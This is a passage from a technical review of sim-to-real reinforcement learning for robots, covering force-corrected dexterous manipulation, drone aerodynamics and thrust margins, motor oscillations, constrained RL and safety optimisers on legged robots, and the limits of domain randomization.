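The recorded finger positions are not enough to train a new policy. A finger that is told to go exactly to an object's surface touches it without pressing. By the spring formula, it presses only if its target lies inside the object. Li and colleagues therefore convert the measured fingertip force $f$ into an extra joint angle:

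$$\tau = J^{\top} f, \qquad \Delta q = K^{-1}\tau$$

The matrix $J$ relates joint movements to fingertip movements, $\tau$ contains the joint torques equivalent to the force, and $K$ is a chosen stiffness for each joint. For example, a torque of 0.1 N·m at a stiffness of 2 N·m per radian moves the target 0.05 rad further into the object. A new policy then learns from the corrected targets and receives the fingertip forces as an input.

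The team tested two skills, with 25 unaided trials for each object:

| Task | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a cuboid | 4 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Flipping a phone | 3 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Both objects together | 14% | 86% |
| Turning three screwdrivers: average progress towards a full turn | 26.0% | 95.3% |

For the cuboid, the operator guided only the thumb, for a total of 2.4 minutes across 30 recorded attempts. Guiding the hand through the whole movement took 13.2 minutes for the same number of attempts. The operator had to help more with the screwdrivers, correcting at least one finger 84% of the time with the smallest one.

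Force information improved the result, though each version had only ten trials. The complete method flipped the cuboid nine times. Without the force-based targets, it succeeded seven times, and the thumb sometimes let go too early. A version that copied only the corrected movements, without force readings, force-based targets or smooth transitions between the person's and the policy's control, succeeded four times.

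Li and colleagues report success and progress but not whether any fingertip exceeded a force limit. Some of the original failures came from pressing too lightly, so the corrected policy may succeed partly by pressing harder. The touch sensors also drift during use, and the software cannot distinguish this drift from a real change in force. If the readings drifted downward, a limit based on them could let the hand press too hard.

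## Air, rotors and crashes of learned drone controllers

A drone depends on air much as a gripper depends on friction, so if a simulator gets the airflow wrong, the real rotors produce more or less force than the simulated ones. Most research on learned drone control uses quadrotors, which have four rotors and steer by spinning some faster than others. The same motors hold the drone up and keep it balanced, so a shortage of thrust can quickly make it lose balance.

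### What the simple rotor model leaves out

Many simulators compute each rotor's thrust $f$ from its speed $\Omega$ alone:

$$f = k_f\,\Omega^2$$

Engineers can measure the constant $k_f$ by fixing a motor and propeller to a test stand. On the stand, the rotor stays in one place and the surrounding air is calm. In flight, several other effects matter:

| Effect | What happens | Limit most at risk |
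|---|---|---|
| Drag | Air resists the drone's motion, which changes its path and the thrust it needs | Distance from obstacles |
| Thrust loss at speed | Air flowing through the rotor reduces the lift of its blades | Maximum motor speed |
| Ground effect | The floor obstructs the air below the rotor, which raises the thrust | Distance from the floor |
| Downwash | Air from a drone overhead pushes down, often harder on one side | Balance |
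| Motor lag | A rotor takes time to change speed | Balance |
| Battery sag | A lower voltage reduces the rotor's top speed | Maximum motor speed |

Ground effect grows quickly close to the floor. A standard approximation multiplies the thrust of a single rotor of radius $R$ at height $z$ by $1/(1-(R/4z)^2)$. The increase is 7% at a height of one radius and 33% at half a radius.

Engineers can calculate thrust in moving air with blade-element-momentum theory, which *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021) applies to drones. The model divides each blade into short pieces and adds up their lift and drag. Because the rotor accelerates the air that passes through it, thrust and airflow depend on each other. The model therefore solves for the air speed at which the lift of the blades matches the thrust calculated from the air's change in momentum. It also covers air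 that arrives at an angle, blades that bend, and the vortex-ring state, in which a descending rotor draws in its own wake.

*NeuroBEM* (2021) adds a neural network to correct this model's remaining errors. On flights at up to 65 km/h, the combination had about half the prediction error of earlier models. The paper also found that aerodynamic effects are insignificant at low speed but become the largest source of modelling error in fast or agile flight. A policy that hovers well on the real drone may therefore still fail in a race.

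### How a tight turn uses up the thrust

Fast, tight turns can leave a quadrotor with little spare thrust. *TACO* by Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describes a 0.46 kg quadrotor whose rotors can produce 18.5 N, or 4.1 times its weight. Under a learned policy, it flew circles of 1.2 m radius at up to 5 m/s, tilted by more than 70 degrees.

A tilted drone holds its height only if the vertical part of its thrust $T$ equals its weight:

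$$T = \frac{mg}{\cos\theta}$$

At a tilt $\theta$ of 70 degrees, this drone needs 13.2 N. The simple model leaves 5.3 N for corrections, but modest losses can remove nearly all of it. Suppose the battery sags until the rotors' top speed is 10% lower. Thrust depends on the square of the speed, so it falls by 19%. Suppose also that the airflow costs another 10%, and that the drone then picks up a 46-gram payload:

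| Condition | Maximum thrust | Thrust needed at 70° | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 18.5 N | 13.2 N | 5.3 N |
| Top rotor speed 10% lower | 15.0 N | 13.2 N | 1.8 N |
| Airflow takes a further 10% | 13.5 N | 13.2 N | 0.3 N |
| Payload adds 10% to the weight | 13.5 N | 14.5 N | −1.0 N |

With a margin of 0.3 N, all four motors are close to their top speed. The policy can still turn the drone by slowing the rotors on one side, but the total thrust then drops and the drone sinks. With the payload, the drone can't hold its height at this tilt.

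These losses are illustrative, not measurements from the real drone. Yin and colleagues included drag, motor lag and battery voltage in their simulator, and their policy receives the measured voltage as an input, so it can account for a weak battery. The racing policy in *SkyDreamer* (2025) instead estimates the drone's changing parameters as it flies. Its developers demonstrated this with and without a fully charged battery.

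### Drones that flew well despite missing physics

Leaving an effect out of the simulator doesn't always make the real drone perform worse. For *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in a simulator that had no drag and let the rotors change thrust instantly. They threw a real 0.67 kg quadrotor into the air, close to upside down and at around 5 m/s, and switched on the policy as it began to fall. They then simulated launches from the same starting conditions and found that the real drone had been steadier than the simulated one.

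Hwangbo and colleagues credit air drag and the gyroscopic effect of the spinning rotors. This is plausible because drag takes energy out of the motion, but they did not test it by adding these effects to the simulator.

They also noticed that the aerodynamics changed considerably near the floor. The rotor speed needed to hover kept changing too, which they attributed to battery level and weight distribution. Their results therefore don't show how much of the disturbance came from ground effect. The drone still flew between waypoints for long periods without failing, though less accurately than conventional controllers can.

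Downwash was also manageable in one set of tests with small drones. Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies without simulating downwash, then ran them on up to eight real Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadrotors. The drones recovered from the disturbed air when they flew close together, and from light collisions with each other and with the ground.

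The training may have prepared them for this. Whenever two simulated drones collided, the simulator pushed and twisted them at random, so the policy learned to recover from many kinds of sudden disturbance. But the team did not count collisions or failed recoveries on the real drones. In simulation, eight drones had 0.02 collisions per drone per minute and 128 drones had 8.63, which fell to 1.37 after further training with 128 drones. A simulator without downwash probably underestimates the danger of tight formations.

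### Commands the motors cannot follow

Simulators often describe motor lag with a single time constant $T_m$:

$$\dot{\Omega} = \frac{\Omega_{\text{cmd}} - \Omega}{T_m}$$

If the rotor's time constant $T_m$ is 50 ms, the rotor completes only 18% of a commanded change within 10 ms. A policy that switches between full and zero thrust every 10 ms could hover in a simulator that doesn't model this lag, but a real rotor would never reach either extreme.

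Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can learn rapid oscillations of this kind. The simulated drone holds its height well, but the real motors can't keep up and the real drone crashes. They present this as a general risk and do not count such crashes.

Oscillating commands also heat the motors. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues studied this in *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), using a racing drone whose policy sets all four motor commands about 730 times a second. Neuroflight, an earlier training system from their research group, had produced smooth commands in simulation. On the real drone, only one of the dozens of policies trained with Neuroflight was controllable, and that policy's commands oscillated at around 330 Hz. The motors overheated, so the team cut the tests short to avoid damaging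 them.

The team then developed a new training method called RE+AL and compared both policies with a conventional controller. The errors below are differences between the commanded and actual rotation speed:

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Average current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.4°/s | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A |
| Neuroflight | 7.3°/s | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A |
| RE+AL | 6.8°/s | 4.2°/s | 5.9 A |

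The Neuroflight policy followed its commands about as accurately as the conventional controller, so the overheating did not show up in its tracking accuracy. The policy's current was measured in a hover test. Hovering takes roughly the same lift with either controller, so most of the extra power it drew probably turned into heat.

RE+AL rewards accurate rotation ($r_s$), moderate thrust ($r_u$) and small changes in the motor commands ($r_c$). Neuroflight added its reward terms together, which lets a policy make up for rough commands with accurate flying. RE+AL takes the geometric mean instead:

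$$r = (r_s\,r_u\,r_c)^{1/3}$$

A policy that scores 1, 1 and 0.1 on the three terms would receive 0.7 from an ordinary average but 0.46 from this formula. Every policy trained with RE+AL could fly the real drone. However, Mysore and colleagues also changed the policy's inputs and the rotation commands used in training, so the hardware results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

Mysore and colleagues stopped training after about a million steps, although errors in simulation were still falling. Policies trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse on the drone, and their motor commands became noisier. The researchers suspect that these policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. They call the finding preliminary and do not report the data because it is incomplete. The finding is consistent with policies exploiting an inaccuracy in the simulator, but the researchers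 did not identify one.

The team also measured how quickly the simulator diverges from reality by replaying motor commands recorded during 160 half-second stretches of real flight. After 3 ms, the simulated and real rotation speeds differed by an average of 3°/s, and the gap kept growing. Mysore and colleagues argue that 3 ms of accuracy is enough because the policy receives new readings every 1.4 ms and can correct its errors. This may be true of rotation, but a motor's temperature depends on its current over a much longer period.

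### Which training choices helped a small drone

A penalty on abrupt commands also made a large difference to the Crazyflie flights that Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* Their training method, SimpleFlight, combines five choices:

- The policy receives the drone's velocity, and its orientation as a rotation matrix.
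- A second network, which estimates future reward during training, also receives the elapsed time.
- The reward penalises the difference between successive commands.
- The simulator uses measured physical parameters and randomises them only selectively.
- Each training update uses a large batch of simulated experience.

The first two mainly improve learning in simulation, while the other three help the policy transfer to the real drone. To test the third choice, the team flew a real Crazyflie along a figure-eight at three speeds, using several ways of smoothing the commands. The table gives the average distance from the intended path:

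| Smoothing method | Up to 0.6 m/s | Up to 1.6 m/s | Up to 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes between commands | 1.6 cm | 2.8 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Penalty on large commands | 4.4 cm | 6.6 cm | 11.0 cm |
| Penalty on jerk, the rate of change of acceleration | 2.4 cm | 4.7 cm | Failed |
| Penalty on acceleration | 18.3 cm | 32.9 cm | Failed |
| Cutting off large commands | 3.5 cm | 7.7 cm | 31.0 cm |
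| Low-pass filter | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The filter may have failed partly because it adds delay, which reduces the delay margin. Some of the fastest flights failed when the penalty had half the weight that the team eventually chose, while heavier penalties made the drone less agile and less accurate.

The team also tested the fourth choice by giving the simulator wrong values for one parameter at a time. These flights were at the middle speed:

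| Parameter | Measured value | Measured value, randomised by ±30% | Value 30% too high | Value 30% too high, randomised by ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 cm | 6.6 cm | Failed | Failed |
| Thrust constant $k_f$ | 2.8 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Inertia | 2.8 cm | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor time constant | 2.8 cm | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |

If the simulator's thrust constant is 30% too high, the real rotors deliver 23% less thrust than the simulated ones, the same shortfall that a 12% drop in rotor speed would cause. Randomisation largely corrected this error, but it made the drone less accurate when the simulator already had the right value. It also didn't help when the simulated mass was wrong, even though the randomised range, about 0.9 to 1.7 times the true mass, included the correct value.

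Chen and colleagues measured the drone's distance from the path, not motor speed or temperature, and they did not separate crashes from other failed flights. They also flew only one policy for each setting, picked at random from three training runs. The results are good evidence about accuracy and failure on this drone, but they don't show how close the successful flights came to the motors' limits.

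### Collisions in drone races

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift, a racing drone, competed against three human champions on a course of seven gates, using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races. It flies fast enough for aerodynamics to matter, but the recorded immediate causes of its ten losses were collisions with the opponent in four races, collisions with a gate in four, and slower flying in two.

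Kaufmann and colleagues do not attribute any of the losses to aerodynamics. Swift had no information about its opponent, which is enough to explain how it could hit the other drone. A gate collision could result from a wrong position estimate, a late reaction or an error in the simulated forces, and the race results don't show which. Timing matters because Swift averaged about 13 m/s in its fastest race, so it travelled about half a metre during its 40 ms reaction time.

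Swift also flew closer to its motors' limits than the human pilots did, which left less thrust for correcting mistakes. It always flew for the fastest possible time, even with a lead that would have let a human pilot slow down. Some of its collision risk may therefore come from its training goal.

The team did take errors in the simulated forces and sensors seriously. They first flew the real course with a simulator-trained policy that received accurate positions from a motion-capture system. During these flights, they recorded the drone's true motion together with the readings from its own sensors. They then used the recordings to build residual models, which predict the difference between the simulator and the real drone. For motion, the residual is an extra force in the simulator's equation:

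$$m\,a = f_{\text{prop}} + f_{\text{aero}} + f_{\text{res}} + m\,g$$

where $f_{\text{prop}}$ is the force from the propellers, $f_{\text{aero}}$ the modelled air resistance and $f_{\text{res}}$ the learned correction. A similar correction applies to the torques.

The motion errors were mostly repeatable, so the team predicted them with nearest-neighbour regression, which uses the most similar recorded moments. The errors in the estimated position were more random, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, which give a range of likely errors for the policy to train on. The team then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

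Kaufmann and colleagues describe the residual models as instrumental in transferring the policy to the real drone. But their corrections depend on the drone, its sensors, the course and the surroundings, and are least reliable in situations the recorded flights did not cover. A retrained policy can enter such situations if it finds a faster line through the gates.

Some collisions come from the reward. Huang and colleagues trained a drone to fly through a forest and rewarded it for keeping a distance from the nearest obstacle in its depth image. In dense surroundings, the policy could earn more by flying at an angle that kept the obstacles ahead out of view, which they call an "ostrich strategy". The policy would still learn this in a simulator with perfectly accurate airflow.

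### Recovering from a fall in wind or with a payload

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to lift a fallen quadrotor off the ground, even from upside down, and bring it to a stable hover. The rotors can spin in reverse to push the drone up when it is inverted. Frequent reversals can overheat the motors, so the controller lets the motors change direction only when the policy reverses the total thrust.

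The policy requests a total thrust and rotation speeds 50 times a second, and a second controller turns these into motor speeds. The team compared two versions of this controller. The simpler one applies a torque based only on the difference between the requested and measured rotation. The other, called incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), also uses the measured motor speeds and angular acceleration:

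$$M_{\text{des}} = M_{\text{est}} + K\,(\alpha_{\text{des}} - \alpha)$$

$M_{\text{est}}$ is the torque the rotors are currently producing, and $\alpha_{\text{des}}$ and $\alpha$ are the desired and measured angular accelerations. If a gust turns the drone, the measured acceleration differs from the desired one, and the controller adds an opposing torque. It makes the same correction whether the cause is wind, a payload or an error in the rotor model.

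Each version made ten attempts on the real drone in each condition. The table shows recoveries without a crash, followed by the average sideways drift in the successful attempts:

| Condition | INDI | Simpler controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 of 10, 0.53 m | 8 of 10, 1.12 m |
| Wind | 8 of 10, 0.84 m | 7 of 10, 1.64 m |
| Added payload | 8 of 10, 0.86 m | 4 of 10, 1.80 m |

INDI did better in all three conditions, but the difference in crashes could be due to chance. Overall, it recovered in 26 of 30 attempts and the simpler controller in 19 of 30. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise about 7% of the time. Drift also affects safety, because a drone that recovers after moving 1.8 m sideways counts as a success in an open room but could hit a wall in a corridor.

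The drift with INDI averaged only 0.35 m in simulation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger drift on hardware mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from images of the ground and can become very unreliable. Even in a test involving wind, the sensor may have caused more of the drift than the air did.

Wind can also cause failures indirectly. Huang and colleagues flew their drone outdoors in a figure-eight at 1.6 m/s. It succeeded on every flight in calm air but on only 33% of flights in a wind of 5.5 to 7.7 m/s. Training with random pushes raised the success rate to 67%. The reported rates are all multiples of one-sixth, so each condition may have had only about six flights.

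The failures had two reported causes. Wind disturbed the drone's orientation, which made its position estimate less accurate. The target point also moved along the path at a fixed pace, so when wind slowed the drone, it fell behind and received inputs that had not occurred in training. Pausing the target until the drone catches up might prevent some of these failures without any change to the simulated air.

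## Writing the limits into training, and what then happened on hardware

Most of the policies described so far learned hardware limits, if at all, through penalties in the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces these penalties with explicit bounds.

### A bound instead of a penalty

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, write the problem as

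$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le \epsilon$$

$J_R$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$, $c_t$ is a cost for violations at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest total cost the engineer allows. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. If a problem has several limits, each has its own bound of this form.

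The choice of cost determines what the bound restricts. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) use two kinds of cost in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. If the cost is 1 when a limit is exceeded and 0 otherwise, the bound restricts the probability of a violation. If the cost is a physical quantity, such as the speed of a sliding foot, the bound restricts its average. For joint angle, speed and torque, they allow a probability of 2.5%, because a bound of zero is hard to meet while the policy explores at random. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the steps' weights add up to 100, so 2.5% corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 2.5.

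One family of algorithms still subtracts a penalty from the reward, but adjusts its weight $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - \epsilon)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight grows as long as the policy exceeds its bound and shrinks once it is inside.

An engineer has to find the weights of ordinary penalties by trial and error. Kim and colleagues show this with a simulated quadruped that moved forward but dragged its body, slid its feet and didn't trot. Fixing all three faults took nine training runs with penalties, but three with constraints. The researchers had to raise the first penalty on body contact 10,000-fold before the contact stopped, and a heavy penalty on sliding then slowed the robot. They chose the sequence of trials themselves, so an experienced engineer might need fewer than nine.

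Meeting a bound in the simulator doesn't guarantee that the robot will meet it, because $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over simulated physics. Suppose a knee has a limit of 25 N·m, and its simulated torque averages 15 N·m with a standard deviation of 5 N·m. If the torque is normally distributed, it exceeds the limit 2.3% of the time, which satisfies a bound of 2.5%. If the real robot needs 10% more torque for every movement, it exceeds the limit 6.1% of the time.

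Constrained training can also leave little margin for such errors, because higher torque often earns more reward and the best policy then lies at the bound. In simulation, one algorithm that Kim and colleagues tested used its whole 2.5% allowance for joint angles. Their preferred algorithm, which starts to penalise a policy before it reaches the bound, used 1.5%.

A constraint also limits only the quantity it is written for. In simulated tests for *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), removing one constraint raised the share of time the robot spent beyond that limit from 6.45% to 52.91%. None of Kim and colleagues' 11 constraints limits temperature, so they can't replace a thermal reward.

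### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations. A violation reduces all the reward that the policy can still earn in the episode, as if the episode had ended with some probability $\delta$:

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,c_i)}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

At every step, the training program goes through four operations:

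1. It computes the amount $c_i$ by which the robot exceeds each limit. A torque of 3.5 N·m against a limit of 3 N·m gives 0.5 N·m.
2. It divides this excess by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest excess in recent training. If that is 2 N·m, the result is 0.25.
3. It multiplies the result by $p_i$, the highest probability that the engineer has set for this limit. A $p_i$ of 0.25 gives about 0.06.
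4. It takes the largest value over all the limits, here more than 60, as $\delta$, and multiplies the current and all later rewards by $1-\delta$.

One such step removes 6% of the remaining reward, and 20 in a row remove 72%. The running average shrinks as the policy improves, so small violations late in training remove as large a share as large ones did at the start. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, which lets the policy learn to recover. The method requires rewards that are never negative, because a policy whose expected remaining reward was negative could increase it by breaking a limit.

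A limit is hard if its $p_i$ is 1, so a violation as large as the recent maximum cancels all further reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues set hard limits on foot forces and on collisions of the knees or body. The other limits, including torque, were soft, with a $p_i$ that rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When the team made every limit hard, the policy earned no reward, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never learns what earns reward.

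The team tested the method on Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motor torque should stay below 3 N·m. In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded this limit 0.5% of the time. With a rival method, N-P3O, the share was 8%, and the robot followed its speed commands less closely. The team had built its own version of N-P3O, which may not have been the best possible one. The year before, Lee and colleagues had used N-P3O on a different robot and averaged less than one speed violation per episode.

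On the real Solo-12, the team tested two versions of their method on four obstacles. One version earned reward for following the commanded speed, while the other treated the speed command as a further constraint. Each entry covers four separately trained policies with ten attempts each:

| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Time above 3 N·m | Speed as constraint: success | Time above 3 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
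| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

The 0.5% violation rates in simulation and on the robot come from different tests, so the match doesn't show that policies break their limits equally often in both. The simulated robot walked on flat ground without terrain information, while the real one climbed obstacles using a height map and policies trained ten times as long. Measuring the gap would require violation rates for the same policies on the same obstacles in simulation.

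A robot can also have a low violation rate because it does less. The first version often stayed at the bottom of the stairs instead of climbing them sideways, and staying there takes little torque. The rate also doesn't show how far a joint exceeds its limit. At 3.4%, at least one joint is over its limit for about two seconds in every minute, but the excess could be 0.1 N·m or 2 N·m.

### What other teams measured on their robots

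Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo, a quadruped, on outdoor routes that included a hiking trail. All three of the limits that its sensors could check stayed well inside the 2.5% bound:

| Limit | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speed | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These percentages are averages over Raibo's 12 joints, whereas the Solo-12 figures count any moment when at least one joint is over its limit. If Raibo's joints exceeded their torque limits one at a time, some joint was over its limit for 2.4% of the walk, or 36 seconds. The simulated and outdoor terrain also differed. The walk is still good evidence that a policy can stay within its bounds during a long outdoor run.

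The limits may be less reliable than the policy's compliance with them, because Kim and colleagues took the speed and torque limits from the robot description file, and these may not match the motors' torque-speed envelope.

Lee and colleagues tested two policies on a quadruped with wheels on its feet: a constrained policy and an ordinary one whose reward included penalties for exceeding the same limits. On the robot, both policies exceeded the joint speed and torque limits used in training, at rates that varied between tests. When the robot crossed a 20 cm block, the constrained policy slowed down before the drop. Its joint speed briefly exceeded the limit twice, and its torque stayed within the limit. The ordinary policy sped up before the drop and exceeded the limits much more often. The team published plots of these results but no violation rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

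In a separate simulated test, Lee and colleagues showed that the cost function affects how often and how far a policy exceeds a limit. A cost of 1 per violation led to 0.53 violations per episode, with an average excess of 1.02. A cost equal to the square of the excess led to 2.77 violations per episode, with an average excess of 0.64. The second policy may be safer for a gear that one large overload could break, even though it exceeds the limit about five times as often.

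The hardware evidence is weaker for Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet and no arms. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained it with Constraints as Terminations, including a limit on foot force. They calculated the ground force on the real robot from its motion and torques and found a mean of 90% of its weight at all speeds, which they take as confirmation that the limit held.

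But the mean force doesn't show how hard the feet land, because over a full walking cycle the ground's average upward force must equal the robot's weight. A robot that stands mostly on one foot at a time will therefore average close to its full weight on that foot, even if every landing produces a damaging peak. Roux and colleagues don't report peak forces or torque violations. Constraints alone weren't enough to make the robot walk, according to their report. The real robot collapsed at once without accurate joint friction in the simulator, and varying the motor delay in training was also necessary.

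### An optimiser between the policy and the motors

Some teams also enforce the limits after training, in software that checks each command before it reaches the motors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, did this on a 30 kg hexapod, a robot with six legs. The policy outputs target joint angles, and a PD formula turns them into desired joint accelerations. An optimiser then looks for accelerations, ground forces and torques that satisfy a ranked list of requirements:

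1. The motion obeys the robot's equations of motion and its limits on torque and joint range.
2. The joints accelerate as the policy wants.
3. The feet don't slip, and the ground forces stay within what friction allows.
4. The body stays steady.

A lower requirement can't override a higher one. On the robot, the optimiser solves this problem 500 times a second, using a friction value that a second network estimates. The team left the third and fourth requirements out of training so it can adjust them on the robot without retraining the policy.

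In 20 simulated trials on slopes and stairs, Wang and colleagues counted three hazards with the optimiser, one slip and two joint collisions. Torque never exceeded the 20 N·m limit. Each of two unconstrained learned policies produced 14 hazards, including five or six torque violations. The optimiser had no torque violations partly because it never commands more than the limit, so its lower number of collisions is more informative.

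For a hardware test, the team covered a foam floor with oiled plastic film and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. They ran the same policy at 1 m/s with an ordinary PD controller and with the optimiser. Under the PD controller, the robot slipped badly after about eight seconds, exceeded its torque limit and knocked its joints. Under the optimiser, it stayed within its torque limit and didn't knock its joints. The policy was the same, so the difference comes from the layer below it. However, the team shows only one run of each and gives no violation rate.

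*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a policy broke limits on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The policy, trained with Constraints as Terminations, broke them 10.04 times a second. Adding an optimiser that changes the policy's commands as little as the limits allow cut the rate by 92%, to 0.80 times a second.

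For joint speed, the optimiser applies a control barrier condition like the one in Olaf's thermal reward:

$$\ddot{q} \le \lambda\,(\dot{q}_{\max} - \dot{q})$$

where $\lambda$ is now a constant that sets how quickly a joint may approach its limit. With a $\lambda$ of 10 per second, a joint that is 1 rad/s below its top speed may accelerate at up to 10 rad/s². If the joint always accelerated exactly as planned, it would never pass the limit.

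The real joint can exceed its speed limit because the optimiser's model of the robot and its estimate of outside forces contain errors. If these errors change the acceleration by at most $\bar{\delta}$, the speed can exceed the limit by up to $\bar{\delta}/\lambda$, or 0.5 rad/s for an error of 5 rad/s². With the optimiser, Muraccioli and colleagues found no violations in simulation, where this error is almost zero, but 0.80 a second on the robot. This difference is more direct evidence of the sim-to-real gap than anything in the Solo-12 results. The team suspects that the estimate of outside forces lags when a foot hits the ground.

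### Training to a tighter limit

Engineers can allow for such errors by training the policy to a stricter limit than the robot's. In the knee example, where the robot needs 10% more torque than the simulator predicts, a training limit of 25 / 1.1 = 22.7 N·m would bring the real violation rate back to 2.3%.

Lee and colleagues used larger margins. They limited the legs to 75 N·m and 6 rad/s in training, although the motors could reach about 100 N·m and 8 rad/s. A short peak above 6 rad/s on the robot therefore did not necessarily exceed the physical limit. But a margin of 25 N·m doesn't cover every contact error. In the earlier calculation for a stiff joint, an early footfall added 42 N·m.

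The margin reduces performance because the policy can't use the torque, speed or range it holds back. In Lee and colleagues' simulated speed test on flat ground, enforcing the 6 rad/s limit with N-P3O reduced the reward by only about 3%. Tighter limits can reduce performance much more. When Wang and colleagues narrowed the range of their hexapod's hip joints, the legs had to swing faster to keep the robot moving at the same speed. If the range is too small, the joints reach their top speed before the robot reaches its commanded speed.

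A policy can also keep its distance from a limit without a second, stricter number. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues prefer adds a term for each constraint to the quantity it maximises:

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\log(\epsilon - J_C)$$

This term falls more and more steeply as the cost approaches its bound, and $k$ sets how early the fall begins. With $k = 100$, the simulated Raibo exceeded its joint-angle range 1.5% of the time. With $k = 10$, that figure dropped to 0.4%, but the robot followed its speed commands less well. With $k = 1{,}000$, the figure rose to 2.3%, and the policy also broke a constraint on unwanted body motion.

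*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin to Constraints as Terminations, so that $\delta$ starts to rise when a joint reaches 70% of its limit. For a leg joint, $\delta$ is 0.19 at 85% of the limit and 0.25 at the limit. In simulation, adding this margin halved the average speed of the upper-body joints. The hardware tests, on a Unitree G1, measured how smoothly the body moved but not how often joints exceeded their limits.

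Engineers usually need a trial on the robot to choose the size of a margin, because they don't know the simulator's error in advance. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026) describes robot arms that lift a part together by its handles. In simulation, limiting the grippers' movement to 2 cm kept the force below 30 N. The simulated gripper lacked a coupling piece that the real one has, so the same policies could still overload the real handles. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained the policies further with limits of 1.5 and 1 cm, which prevented damage on the real robots.

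A margin can also be extra distance. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a robot called AIREC learns to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so policies learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped a real one. No limit on the robot's joints would have prevented this. The team enlarged the wheelchair's collision shape in the simulator, and the robot then stayed clear of the real chair.

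## Domain randomization: which violations it prevents and which it misses

Domain randomization trains the policy on many slightly different simulated robots, in the hope that the real one will resemble some of them. This differs from a safety margin, which protects one quantity by a fixed amount.

Engineers list the physical parameters they are unsure about and choose a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value from each range and simulates a robot with those values. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives typical ranges for TOCABI, the 100 kg humanoid that lost its balance on a one-centimetre box. The team varied ground friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40%, the torque per ampere of each motor by up to 20%, and the delay of each command from 0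 to 10 ms.

Training then looks for the policy that does best on average. With explicit limits, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_R(\pi,\xi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[J_C(\pi,\xi)\right] \le \epsilon$$

where $\xi$ is one set of parameter values and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the program draws it. As before, $J_R$ is the total reward, $J_C$ the total cost of violations and $\epsilon$ the budget. Training without explicit limits drops the condition on the right.

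### How an average hides a dangerous robot

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine out of ten equally likely simulators and a cost of 5 in the tenth, perhaps the one with the heaviest payload. The average is 0.5, which meets a budget of 1. If the real robot resembles the tenth simulator, its cost will be five times the budget. Sampling a thousand simulators in the same proportions gives the same average, so more computing power doesn't solve the problem.

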